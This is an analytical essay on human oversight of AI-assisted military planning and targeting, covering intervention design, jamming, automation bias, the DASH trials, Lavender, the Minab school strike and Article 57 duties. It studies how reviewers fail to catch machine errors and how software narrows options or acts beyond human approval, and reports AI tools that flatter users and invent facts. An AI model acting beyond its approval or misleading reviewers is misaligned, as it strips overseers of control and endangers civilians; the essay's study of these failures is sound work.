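Ending an operation is so drastic that people need other ways to correct the software. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) examines such corrections in civilian systems such as self-parking cars and automated warehouses. Herrmann points out that people avoid emergency stop buttons because restarting is slow and costly, so they let a faulty process run. He uses "intervenability" to mean designing a system so that people can temporarily change its behaviour before it resumes normal work.

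Herrmann ranks interventions in six levels by how much planning they require. A pause requires the least, as when a driver stops an automatic parking manoeuvre until a group of children has passed. The second level is taking the wheel, and the third is changing a rule or threshold for the present case. The higher levels are trying out a change, changing how the system handles future cases, and changing several processes that affect one another. He derived the ranking from a psychological theory of how people plan actions and did not test it on users.

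The ranking needs changes for a military campaign. The times in the table below are rough guesses for the strait.

| Intervention | Example | Time needed | What the person has to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto one action | Cancel the attack on a warehouse | Minutes | What is in and around the warehouse |
| Change a limit | Forbid attacks within 500 metres of the hospital | Ten minutes to an hour | Which other planned actions the new limit affects |
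| Suspend a phase | Stop clearing the channel for a day | An hour or more | Which forces depend on the minesweepers |
| Take over | Have the staff direct every unit themselves | Hours | What every unit is doing and why |
| End the operation | Withdraw all forces | Minutes to order, hours or days to complete | How to get everyone out safely |

Taking over is near the bottom of Herrmann's scale because a driver already knows how to park and can see the whole street. A staff that takes over from campaign software has to learn what dozens of units are doing while those units keep moving. The officers may also be out of practice. They could realistically take over one drone, but probably not a whole campaign at short notice.

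Pausing can also be difficult. Pausing one drone is as simple as pausing a parking car, but suspending the minesweeping is at the top of Herrmann's scale because it changes what the aircraft, escorts and tankers should do.

Changing a limit is often the best use of a reviewer's time, because one new rule can cover many attacks. An officer who has vetoed five strikes near the hospital could forbid all strikes there. Herrmann similarly argues that if people keep making the same correction to a civilian system, someone should change the system permanently. But the officer needs to consider what else the new limit would prevent. If launchers beside the hospital start firing at the minesweepers, the software can't assign anything to destroy the launchers.

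Herrmann's requirement that interventions end by themselves is harder to accept in war. He gives the example of truck drivers who switch off an automatic brake before a busy junction and forget to switch it on again. A pause that ends automatically would prevent that, and it would suit a ship's missile defences. But a pause on attacks should last until a person lifts it. If an officer pauses strikes on the port town and the pause runs out after an hour, the software resumes them even if the families are still on the quay.

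### When nobody answers

All these interventions need a working connection. Van Diggelen and colleagues give poor connections as one of three reasons armed forces want autonomous systems, along with high speed and large numbers of robots. A tunnel or a building can block a signal, and an enemy can jam it. The Iran campaign opened with an attack on the other side's communications, so a coalition should expect attacks on its own.

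Suppose the drone asks for approval to attack a warehouse and receives no reply. The request may never have arrived, the officer may still be thinking, or she may have sent a refusal that the enemy jammed. The software can't tell which of these happened. Likewise, if the officer sends a veto and gets no confirmation, she doesn't know whether it arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem and have proved that no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree.

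The designers therefore have to decide beforehand what the drone does when no answer comes. It can circle and wait, which keeps the choice open longest, but it burns fuel and may get shot down. It can continue with the last plan it received. That suits an escort ship shielding a tanker, but in an attack it makes the veto useless when the enemy is jamming. Or it can withdraw, which is safest for civilians but lets the enemy drive off a whole force with a jammer.

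What a system does when nobody can step in in time should depend on which mistake people could correct afterwards. A drone that wrongly returns to base can fly again, but nobody can undo a bomb on a crowded quay, so an attack that still needs approval should wait for it. A ship that holds its fire against an incoming missile may sink, so its defences should keep working. The rules for different systems also have to fit together. If jamming makes the drones withdraw while the minesweepers continue, the minesweepers lose their protection without anyone having decided to remove it.

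People can lose control without losing the link entirely. van Diggelen and colleagues had eight soldiers carry out a search-and-rescue mission with robots in virtual reality. The soldiers reported feeling less in control when they didn't know what a robot was doing out of sight. Some also said they didn't want to approve many of the robot's activities one by one. The study was small and the robots were unarmed, but campaign designers will recognize the conflict between wanting to know more about the machines and not wanting more to do.

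### Options that disappear before the veto

A person may have plenty of time to step in and still have very few options. *Synthesized Command & Control*, an opinion article by Annett and Giordano in Breaking Defense, argues that final approval of a strike comes far too late to serve as human control. By then, algorithms may already have positioned the forces and prioritized the targets, which limits what the person can sensibly decide.

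In the strait, the software moves the minesweepers to the northern end of the channel at 01:00 on day two, because starting there worked best in its simulations. No weapon is involved, so nobody has to approve the move. When the launchers enter the port town at 06:00, the staff want to clear the southern channel instead, but the minesweepers are now five hours away from it and within range of the launchers. The software proposes bombing the warehouses at once. The commander can still refuse, but refusing now means leaving the minesweepers in range for hours. Five hours earlier, the commander could have kept them in the south with almost no downside.

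Priorities can narrow the choice in the same way, whether software or people set them. War on the Rocks describes a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander ever sees. Aydogan reports that, according to CNN's sources, analysts before the Iran war updated their information on mobile and more threatening targets first, which left fixed sites such as the one in Minab largely unverified. That was a reasonable use of scarce time, but it meant that commanders approved some strikes using information more than ten years old.

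Early moves can add options as well as remove them. Moving US forces towards Iran over 30 days gave the president choices he would not otherwise have had, including the choice to wait. The danger comes from moves that suit only one plan and take a long time to reverse.

Requiring approval at every step would not solve this because, as Annett and Giordano point out, it would sacrifice the speed that makes the software attractive. War on the Rocks adds that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. A headquarters could instead require approval only for moves that take a long time to undo. The software could reroute a surveillance drone on its own, since that can be reversed in minutes. Sending the minesweepers north takes five hours to reverse, so an officer should approve it first, even at one in the morning.

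## How good are machine-made plans, and do reviewers catch the bad ones?

An officer who gets up at one in the morning to approve the minesweepers' move is useful only if she can tell a good move from a bad one. The harm a force does by mistake therefore depends both on its software and on the people who review the software's work. For any batch of proposals,

bad actions that get through = proposals × share that are bad × share of the bad ones that reviewers miss

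Suppose the coalition's software proposes 1,000 strikes in a day, and 5 per cent are bad, meaning a well-informed commander would reject them. Reviewers miss 40 per cent of the bad ones, so 20 of the 50 get through. An update then raises the output to 5,000 proposals a day without changing the software's accuracy. The same reviewers now have a fifth of the time for each proposal and miss 70 per cent of the bad ones, so 175 of the 250 get through. The force now carries out almost nine times as many bad strikes.

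| Proposals | Share bad | Share of bad ones missed | Bad actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 40% | 20 |
| 5,000 | 5% | 70% | 175 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 70% | 35 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 90% | 45 |

Better software helps a great deal, as the third row shows. The last row allows for the side effect that people get worse at finding mistakes as mistakes become rarer. Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues tested this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), with a task similar to screening luggage. People missed the object 7 per cent of the time when half the images contained it, and 30 per cent of the time when only one in a hundred did.

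The formula counts all bad actions equally, though bombing an empty shed does far less harm than bombing a school. It also leaves out the good proposals that a nervous reviewer rejects. But it shows why a claim about accuracy or human approval is not enough by itself to judge a system.

### The Air Force's planning trials

The best public figures on the share of bad plans come from the US Air Force, which ran three trials in 2025 called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The participants were battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight. In the first trial, according to ExecutiveGov, they first set a baseline by working through a combat scenario with only their existing tools. The Air Force claimed that AI then made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*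 (2025).

In the second trial, human staff and software each planned strikes on a given set of targets with specified aircraft and weapons. The staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, about 400 times the rate. Major General Robert Claude, who gave reporters these figures, said that not all of the software's plans would have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather. A reviewer needs more expertise to notice such a mistake than an obvious one, such as sending tanks on an air mission.

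*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an article by Henley of the Air Force's public affairs staff, is more favourable and puts the software's accuracy on a par with that of humans. Both accounts can be right, because people also write plans that wouldn't work. Henley adds that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. If a tool produced 6,000 solutions in an hour and 70 per cent were valid, 1,800 would be invalid, and a reviewer would have to check each solution in 0.6 seconds to keep up.

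The third trial, in the autumn, used more unusual problems, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. The operators came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the humans typically took around 19 minutes and only 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options were valid.

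Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave several reasons for caution about this result in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most knew air operations but also had to plan for ships, satellites and jammers, using about 20 pages of documents they had only just received. The company that scored 97 per cent had cleaned up all the data and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. A headquarters at war would have to repeat that work whenever the information changed. Human organizers simulated the weather that had caused problems for the software in the second trial, announcing closed airfields and delays by hand.

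Ohlund also said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan that forces can execute. If software did all 13 steps and each independently succeeded 97 per cent of the time, about two-thirds of plans would have no failed step (0.97 to the power of 13 is 0.67). Later steps might correct earlier mistakes, so the share of sound plans could be higher.

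Speed also offsets some of the gain in accuracy. A human team that finishes an option every 19 minutes produces about three an hour, and at the trial's error rate one or two of them are bad. Software that finishes one a minute produces 60 an hour, and at a 3 per cent error rate about two are bad. The reviewer faces nearly the same number of bad options per hour but has to find them among about 58 good ones.

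The DASH trials continued in 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later trial in which the rules of engagement changed during the scenario, which is closer to a real campaign. The article doesn't report how many plans were viable. Comparing DASH with COA-GPT, the 2024 program whose side lost more units than a human expert's did, can't show progress either, because COA-GPT was tested in simulated battles and the DASH figures are judgments of whether a plan would work.

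### Judgement that no data supply

All three DASH trials dealt with tactical problems, where a plan works if it gets the aircraft to the target with enough fuel. A campaign planner has to decide which targets are worth attacking, and people disagree about how much of that work software can do.

CSIS's 2025 study, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, is optimistic about military staffs that rely on AI, and examines three models of them. It describes the American staff system as a 200-year-old inheritance from Napoleon that is too slow for modern war, and credits AI with cutting decisions from days to minutes. In Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures that haven’t changed much* (2025), one of the researchers adds that headquarters have grown so large that they are a nightmare to coordinate. That may well be true, but planning faster does not lower the share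 of bad plans, and a smaller staff has fewer people to notice them.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, argue that armies cannot yet reorganize their staffs around AI agents. Their article draws on exercises at the US Army War College. In one, with officers from the Army's command for North America, language models were unreliable at calculation, at reasoning about geography and at remembering long material. An agent carrying out a series of tasks by itself would need to do all three.

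In an exercise on 1 July 2025, student Army strategists wrote American policy for a crisis that began with a Chinese cyberattack. They could consult Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the software's first recommendation. But the scenario did not mention Taiwan, and neither the students nor the software brought it up, though the exercise's lead facilitator thought any answer should address it.

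Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models can only predict from patterns in past data (induction), whereas command requires guessing an explanation for something new (abduction). Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen made a similar argument in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023). In the strait, a program trained on past convoy battles might treat the launchers' move into the port town as a search for cover, while an experienced officer might guess that the enemy wants the coalition to bomb the town on camera.

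The Taiwan exercise is weak evidence for such a limit, because the students missed the same thing. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. The failures of GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have overtaken, are also not enough to show that no model can ever make such guesses.

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay's argument in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) depends less on how clever the models are. They argue that human judgement becomes more important as AI makes prediction easier, because a decision also requires data and judgement about what matters and how much. Software can therefore take over much of logistics, where the data are good and people agree on what counts as success, but people have to decide when the data are poor and the aims are contested. War makes both problems worse because the enemy tries to corrupt the data and governments change their minds about what they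 want.

A better model could forecast more accurately that bombing the port would kill 30 civilians and save one tanker, but it could not determine from the data whether the coalition should accept that exchange. Someone could assign values to civilian lives and tankers in the scoring function, but they would be making that judgement in advance, for situations nobody had seen yet.

Campaigns are also hard to learn from. A developer can test a route planner on thousands of flights whose outcomes are known, but each campaign happens once, and historians still argue about why it turned out as it did. Nobody can therefore produce a figure for campaign plans like the 97 per cent in the Air Force's trial. Without knowing what share of campaign plans are bad, a commander cannot know how closely to review the next one.

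### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistakes. People may follow a recommendation that other information on their screen contradicts, or they may miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. People can make either mistake without being lazy. Someone who has checked 200 correct proposals has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and checking it takes time from other work.

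People who only monitor a machine also lose track of what is happening. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had participants make navigation decisions for a car journey with varying amounts of help from a computer, which then failed. Those who had left the decisions entirely to the computer took longer to decide for themselves afterwards. They had noticed the basic facts as well as the others but understood less of what those facts meant. The loss was smaller at intermediate levels of automation, where people still took part in deciding. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss to the change from active to passive thinking.

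Ohlund said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* that with a human on the loop, the computer makes all the recommendations and puts them in order, and the person "will then just make some final decisions". In the older sense of the term, a person only watches and can override. Ohlund's version keeps human approval, but it removes most of the active thinking that protected Endsley and Kiris's participants.

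A little training in AI could lead sceptical officers to trust it too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and gave some of them advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to follow its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew the most. However, the participants were members of the public whose mistakes had no consequences, and trained officers may behave differently.

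In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed participants images of enemies and civilians, had them choose whether to kill, and then gave them a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, so its objections contained no information. Participants still reversed their decision in most of those cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. They were not soldiers either, and they had nothing else to check the robot against, whereas a headquarters usually would.

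On 18 July 2025, Wilcox and Metcalf observed a game during a course for officers who serve on theatre-level staffs. Early on, one team asked the software Donovan for a plan. The plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The officers realized this half an hour into play, yet one of them still deferred to the software and said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team's attachment to the first plan delayed the necessary changes and nearly lost it the game. This was one team in one game, with no comparison group to show how often officers cling to a colleague's bad plan. But it suggests that a review can fail even when reviewers find the mistake, if they aren't willing to act on it.

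They advise planners to think a problem through before consulting the software and to see the software fail in training. They also advise a staff to stop using it whenever the officers no longer understand their own plan. Thinking the problem through first would counter the effect Endsley and Kiris found, but it gives up much of the time saved. If a team thinks for 16 minutes before asking for a plan, it gains little speed from software that produces one in eight seconds.

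### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two shootdowns by the American Patriot air defence system show what these habits can lead to in combat. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was apparently not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

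A British inquiry found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had trained to recognize general types of threat but had little practice spotting false alarms. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. That design suits a mass missile attack, in which a slow crew might lose the base it defends. In the Iraq war, however, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while Patriots had only nine or so enemy missiles to engage.

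So many friendly aircraft were flying that even a tiny rate of wrong classifications was likely to produce some dangerous ones, and the crews were the only remaining check. They were formally able to refuse, but a crew that has a minute to decide, sees a missile symbol on the screen and has been trained to believe it will rarely do so.

### Lavender and "accept, accept, accept"

The best-known claim about rushed reviews of AI targeting concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and sources said the main check was whether the person was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

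The Israeli army disputed this account, saying it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces may attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. The dispute remains unsettled because no outside body has been able to inspect the system or its records.

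If the officers' figures are right, 3,700 of the 37,000 markings were wrong. Checking whether the target is male would catch almost none of these errors, since a male teacher wrongly marked as a fighter would pass. What the reviewer looked for matters more here than how many seconds the check took. If the army's account is right, analysts did a separate review, but nobody outside the army knows what share of errors it missed. Neither account includes the number of wrongly marked people who were attacked.

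A longer check may not help if each piece of evidence is the output of software. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional analyst who has three minutes to review a man's risk score of seven out of ten. The score depends on machine-translated posts, phone contacts and camera sightings, and the only translator is off duty. The analyst skips the last items and confirms the score. The story illustrates how a person can read the supporting evidence and still have no independent view, though it proves nothing about any real army.

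The American targeter who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" was in a similar position. According to GZERO Media, he could see little about why the machine had flagged each target. Manson, who told the story, said the US military knows that AI can flatter its users, escalate, show bias and invent facts, but does not yet have sufficient fixes. His clicks do not prove that any target was wrong, since a careful reviewer should accept most good proposals, but a careless reviewer would leave the same record by accepting bad ones. Patricia Brennan argues in her Washington Institute article that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, which is very hard if the screen shows no reasons.

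### The school in Minab

The deadliest known case is the American attack on the elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Amnesty International counts 156 dead, more than 120 of them children, and a United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Lyngaas reported in May that Iranian state media put the number of children killed at 168 or more.

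As of late November, the Pentagon had not published its investigation, which began in March. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that advisers to Hegseth wanted to hold it back until after the midterms at the earliest. Its findings are known only through officials who took part and spoke to reporters anonymously.

By their account, people made the original error. The building stood on land that had been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the intelligence database still listed it as a military site. Commercial satellite pictures show that walls separated it from the base by 2017 and that it had a football pitch and play markings by 2018. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports a New York Times finding that targeting officials used a picture about seven years old that did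 not show the school. A picture that old would date from about 2019 and should have shown the pitch, so the one officials used may have been older or less clear.

Staff then entered the site in Maven with other possible targets, and it became a recommended target for the first day. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that preparing target lists had taken hours in past conflicts and now took several minutes. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, but the officials could not explain why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

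Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. The officials don't know whether one would have caught the error.

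On this evidence, the bad entry was years old and AI did not create it. But AI may have helped it through, because the software let staff assemble a long list very quickly and gave some of them false confidence that someone or something had checked the data. This is the second kind of automation bias, in which people treat the absence of a warning as a sign of safety.

The officials describe staff who waited for warnings that did not come, but CNN's sources said commanders set aside the software's alerts about old information to move quickly. Both accounts could be true if the alerts concerned other targets or reached other people. Either Maven issued a warning about this site and its users ignored it, or they relied on a check that did not exist. Only the system's records could show which happened, how the software ranked the school, and what the approving commander saw.

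David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, given how the US military says it works, but the school was still hit. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said more generally that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

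### Using AI to challenge proposals

People also make such mistakes without AI. On 7 May 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to attack a Yugoslav arms agency but had located it wrongly, and the databases that should have revealed the error still listed the embassy at its old address. Several reviews missed the mistake. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after analysts had followed an aid worker's car for hours and mistaken him for a terrorist. In the Air Force's third trial, more than half of the human planners' options were rejected. A fair assessment therefore compares AI-assisted staffs with real staffs working without AI, who are often tired and badly informed.

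Software could also help reviewers. The essay in War on the Rocks proposes a "live red team", an AI system that challenges each targeting recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds before a commander sees it. It could also find relevant precedents or warn that a strike would offend an ally. The essay argues that this could make oversight better than people could provide alone, while keeping up with the pace of the war.

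Palantir's Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to a person familiar with the matter who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. The source said the system had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many it has caught, how serious they were, or how many it missed.

The invented figures from the start of this section illustrate what such a checker might achieve. Of 5,000 proposals, 250 are bad. Suppose the checker flags 80 per cent of the bad ones and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the good ones. The staff then review only 675 proposals, of which 200 are bad and 475 are false alarms. Almost a third of the proposals they see are now bad, which keeps them alert, and they have more than seven times as long for each. If they miss a fifth of the 200, 40 bad proposals get through, along with the 50 that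 the checker never flagged. The total of 90 is about half of the 175 that got through before.

The gain depends on people acting on the flags. If hurried commanders override every flag, all 250 bad proposals get through. That is worse than having no checker, because nobody is reviewing the proposals it didn't flag. CNN's account of the alerts before the Iran war is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

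A checker can also miss the same errors as the planner. One that read only the official database would have found the Minab school still wrongly listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, with nothing there to contradict the listing, and would have raised no objection. To catch the error, it would have needed new satellite pictures or the analyst's 2019 note, which was stored in a separate tool. Using a different AI model as the checker would not solve this if both models read the same records.

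The War on the Rocks essay acknowledges that people may defer to such a system too, and that mistakes will be hard to learn from if nobody can reconstruct its reasoning. After the Kabul strike, investigators could establish what the analysts had seen and assumed. The essay says the system must be designed to address these problems, including by keeping records that outsiders can audit.

An armed force could test its reviewers and checkers without waiting for a disaster. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. During exercises, a headquarters could add strikes on known schools or hospitals to the target list, with the buildings' old military labels still attached, and count how many its staff approve.

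## What does the law of war ask of the people who plan and approve attacks?

An officer who approves a strike on a school because a database still lists it as a barracks has not necessarily broken the law. Under the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, whether she has depends more on what she knew and what she did to check than on the result. The rules on attacks rest on three principles. Distinction allows forces to aim only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm planners expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precautions are the steps attackers must take to avoid or reduce civilian harm, even when the target is lawful.

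Geairon (2026) observes in *Deciding under algorithms* that armed forces now use AI mostly before any weapon fires, in planning, targeting and assessing effects. The duties of planners therefore matter at least as much as the rules on weapons, though much of the legal debate about military AI concerns autonomous weapons.

### Article 57

Most of those duties are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article's first paragraph requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, points out that "military operations" includes troop movements and manoeuvres before combat as well as attacks. The duty of constant care therefore applies when the coalition's software sends the minesweepers north at 01:00, even though nobody fires a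 weapon.

The second paragraph covers attacks, and most of its duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and they must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimize civilian harm. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, pilots were told to attack city bridges lengthwise so that bombs that missed would fall in the river and not on houses. Those who plan or approve an attack must not launch it if they expect excessive civilian harm. Attackers must also warn civilians when circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, the third paragraph requires attackers to pick the one that endangers civilians least.

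"Feasible" means that planners don't have to be certain. Quéguiner, then a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), writes that they must use the most effective means reasonably available and look for more information when in doubt. States don't have to buy the most precise weapons on the market, but in his view they must use the most precise ones they own wherever that is practical. By the same reasoning, a headquarters with working software that detects outdated intelligence could not ignore its alerts just to save time.

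A separate rule requires that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This rule doesn't mention planners or deciders, and Quéguiner reads it as binding at every level, above all on the people carrying out the attack, who may see things the planners could not.

### Which states Article 57 binds

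More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Russia, China and nearly all NATO members. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. The treaty itself therefore bound none of the three main parties to the 2026 Iran war.

They were still bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they accept them as legally binding. A 2005 ICRC study lists the main duties in Article 57 as custom. The US government has criticized the study's methods but accepts the central obligation. In 2019 Paul Ney, then the Department of Defense's general counsel, named feasible precautions, alongside distinction and proportionality, among the aims of the law of war. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Eric Talbot Jensen, 2020) quotes Ney and also treats the second paragraph of Article 57 as binding on all states. (Jensen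 is a law professor, not the Jensen who tested language models on nuclear crises.) The deeper disagreement is over how people can meet these duties when software keeps changing the plan.

### Who is the planner?

Software can't owe a legal duty, so "those who plan or decide" must be people, but it is less clear which people. In the receding-horizon example, a commander approved six steps at 08:00, and twenty hours later the force carried out the sixth version of the last step. A staff officer had set the limits, an engineer had written the scoring function, and a watch officer was on duty when the drone took off, but none of them had chosen the target.

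When states drafted the Protocol, Switzerland objected that the phrase might burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. According to the 1987 commentary that Jensen quotes, a very large majority still wanted one provision to cover every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to make very serious decisions about civilians. The wording is therefore broad enough to include both a commander who sets the software's aims and a lieutenant who lets one of its tasks go ahead.

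Jensen thinks this breadth leaves no gap in responsibility, which falls on commanders at every level and on the people who research, produce, review and approve the system. He relies on the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof's example of a fighter pilot who bombs a target through bad weather without ever seeing it, trusting the aircraft's computer and the people who validated the target. Nobody considers this unlawful in itself, although the pilot has made almost no judgement about the target.

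In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) holds that people must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out are lawful, and that they cannot delegate this to a machine process. Jensen, however, argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not specify that a human must do it. If software eventually does the analysis better than people can, he wants the law to require that higher standard. When he wrote, states had not agreed on how much human control the law requires.

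Ekelhof's example shows how the two positions differ. Her pilot can rely on the targeting cell because people there, including a lawyer, have reviewed that particular target. If software picks a target after the last human review, everyone in the chain may be relying on a judgement that nobody made. Jensen is probably right that somebody is still responsible, since a commander who leaves the software running has decided to allow the attacks that follow. But spreading responsibility over more people doesn't ensure that any of them checked the target.

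### What counts as one attack?

How much a single approval can cover depends partly on what counts as an attack. Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025) explains that these are acts likely to injure or kill people or to damage objects, which excludes reconnaissance and convoy movements. The definition doesn't specify how large an attack is, so it would cover one bomb and might cover a day of strikes on a port. Some lawyers would include a whole coordinated operation.

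The choice can change the result of a proportionality assessment. Suppose the coalition plans 40 strikes, each on one launcher. The staff expect 39 of them to harm no civilians and the last, in the port town, to kill 30. Judged alone, that strike kills 30 civilians to destroy one launcher, but if the whole operation counts as one attack, the same 30 deaths are weighed against 40 launchers, which can obscure how much harm the port-town strike does for what it gains.

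Judging each strike alone can also mislead. Quéguiner describes planners who want to stop an advancing army by destroying every bridge over a river. Destroying one bridge achieves little while the others stand, so each pilot might think his own strike is disproportionate even if the whole operation is not. Several NATO members, including Britain and Germany, declared when they joined the Protocol that military advantage means the advantage from the attack as a whole.

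But the Protocol limits how far planners can take this. Article 51 forbids them to bombard clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were a single target. Quéguiner adds that a tank driver who finds a crowd sheltering under one of the bridges can't assume the planners allowed for it. He must at least hold his fire until the civilians can leave or his superiors confirm the order. A sensible reading would let planners add up the advantages of strikes that depend on one another, like those on the bridges, but not those on the launchers, because the other 39 strikes are worth nearly as much without the one in the town.

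People who accept limits set in advance would allow one standing approval to cover any number of strikes, as long as each strike within the limits is lawful. NATO commanders already approve long lists of targets with one signature. The ICRC doesn't rule out assessing strikes in advance either, but for autonomous weapons it requires commanders to judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon could make would be lawful. Commanders might manage that for one drone over an empty stretch of sea for an hour, but nobody could do it for software that may pick any launcher within 20 kilometres of the strait for six days and revises its plan every 5 minutes.

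An approval also goes out of date. Quéguiner writes that if time passes between the decision and the attack, the attackers must update their information in case the target's nature has changed, though he gives no deadline. If a commander approved bombing the launchers when they stood on open coast, that approval can't by itself justify bombing them beside a hospital, even if its wording covers both locations.

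The definition also causes problems in cyber operations. The Lieber Institute's article gives a hypothetical example of two allied states using the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. The malware disables military systems and has severe knock-on effects for civilians, but physically breaks nothing. One ally considers this an attack and applies all the rules on precautions, while the other considers it an ordinary operation and doesn't. A coalition plan that begins by shutting down the port's computers could therefore need a full legal assessment in one country and a much lighter one in another.

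### What if nobody is placed to notice?

Attackers have sometimes met the duty to cancel after an attack had begun. On 14 April 1999, during the Kosovo war, NATO planners began to doubt whether a convoy they were attacking was military. They suspended the attack for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and cancelled when they learned that the convoy included civilian vehicles. That week NATO also described a pilot who had noticed a church near the radar he was attacking and steered his bomb into some woods after releasing it. Quéguiner uses both cases to illustrate the rule, but notes that the planners might still be liable for the first wave of attacks on the convoy.

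In both cases someone was watching. Suppose instead that the coalition's drone films families on the quay, but the footage goes to a server, where software searches it only for launchers. On a narrow reading of the rule, the danger never became "apparent" to anyone, so nobody had to cancel the attack. A headquarters could then reduce its duties by looking less, which would defeat the rule's purpose.

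The duty of constant care is the best argument against that reading. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study in which legal experts, including Jensen, applied existing law to cyber operations, interprets "constant" as requiring awareness of the situation at all times, not only during preparation. Commanders would then have to arrange for someone or something to notice important changes. Under the ICRC's view of human judgement, a person must be able to assess the new circumstances. Jensen would accept a machine doing this, but he insists that every autonomous system be able to cancel or suspend an attack in response to evidence, whether it comes from outside or from the system's own sensors.

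Jensen also accepts that some attacks can't be stopped once they have begun. He quotes two weapons researchers, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who point out that a thrown rock can't be called back. That doesn't make rocks or artillery shells illegal. But a shell lands soon after a person's last chance to check the target, while software with a standing approval may launch its next attack three days after anyone last considered the target.

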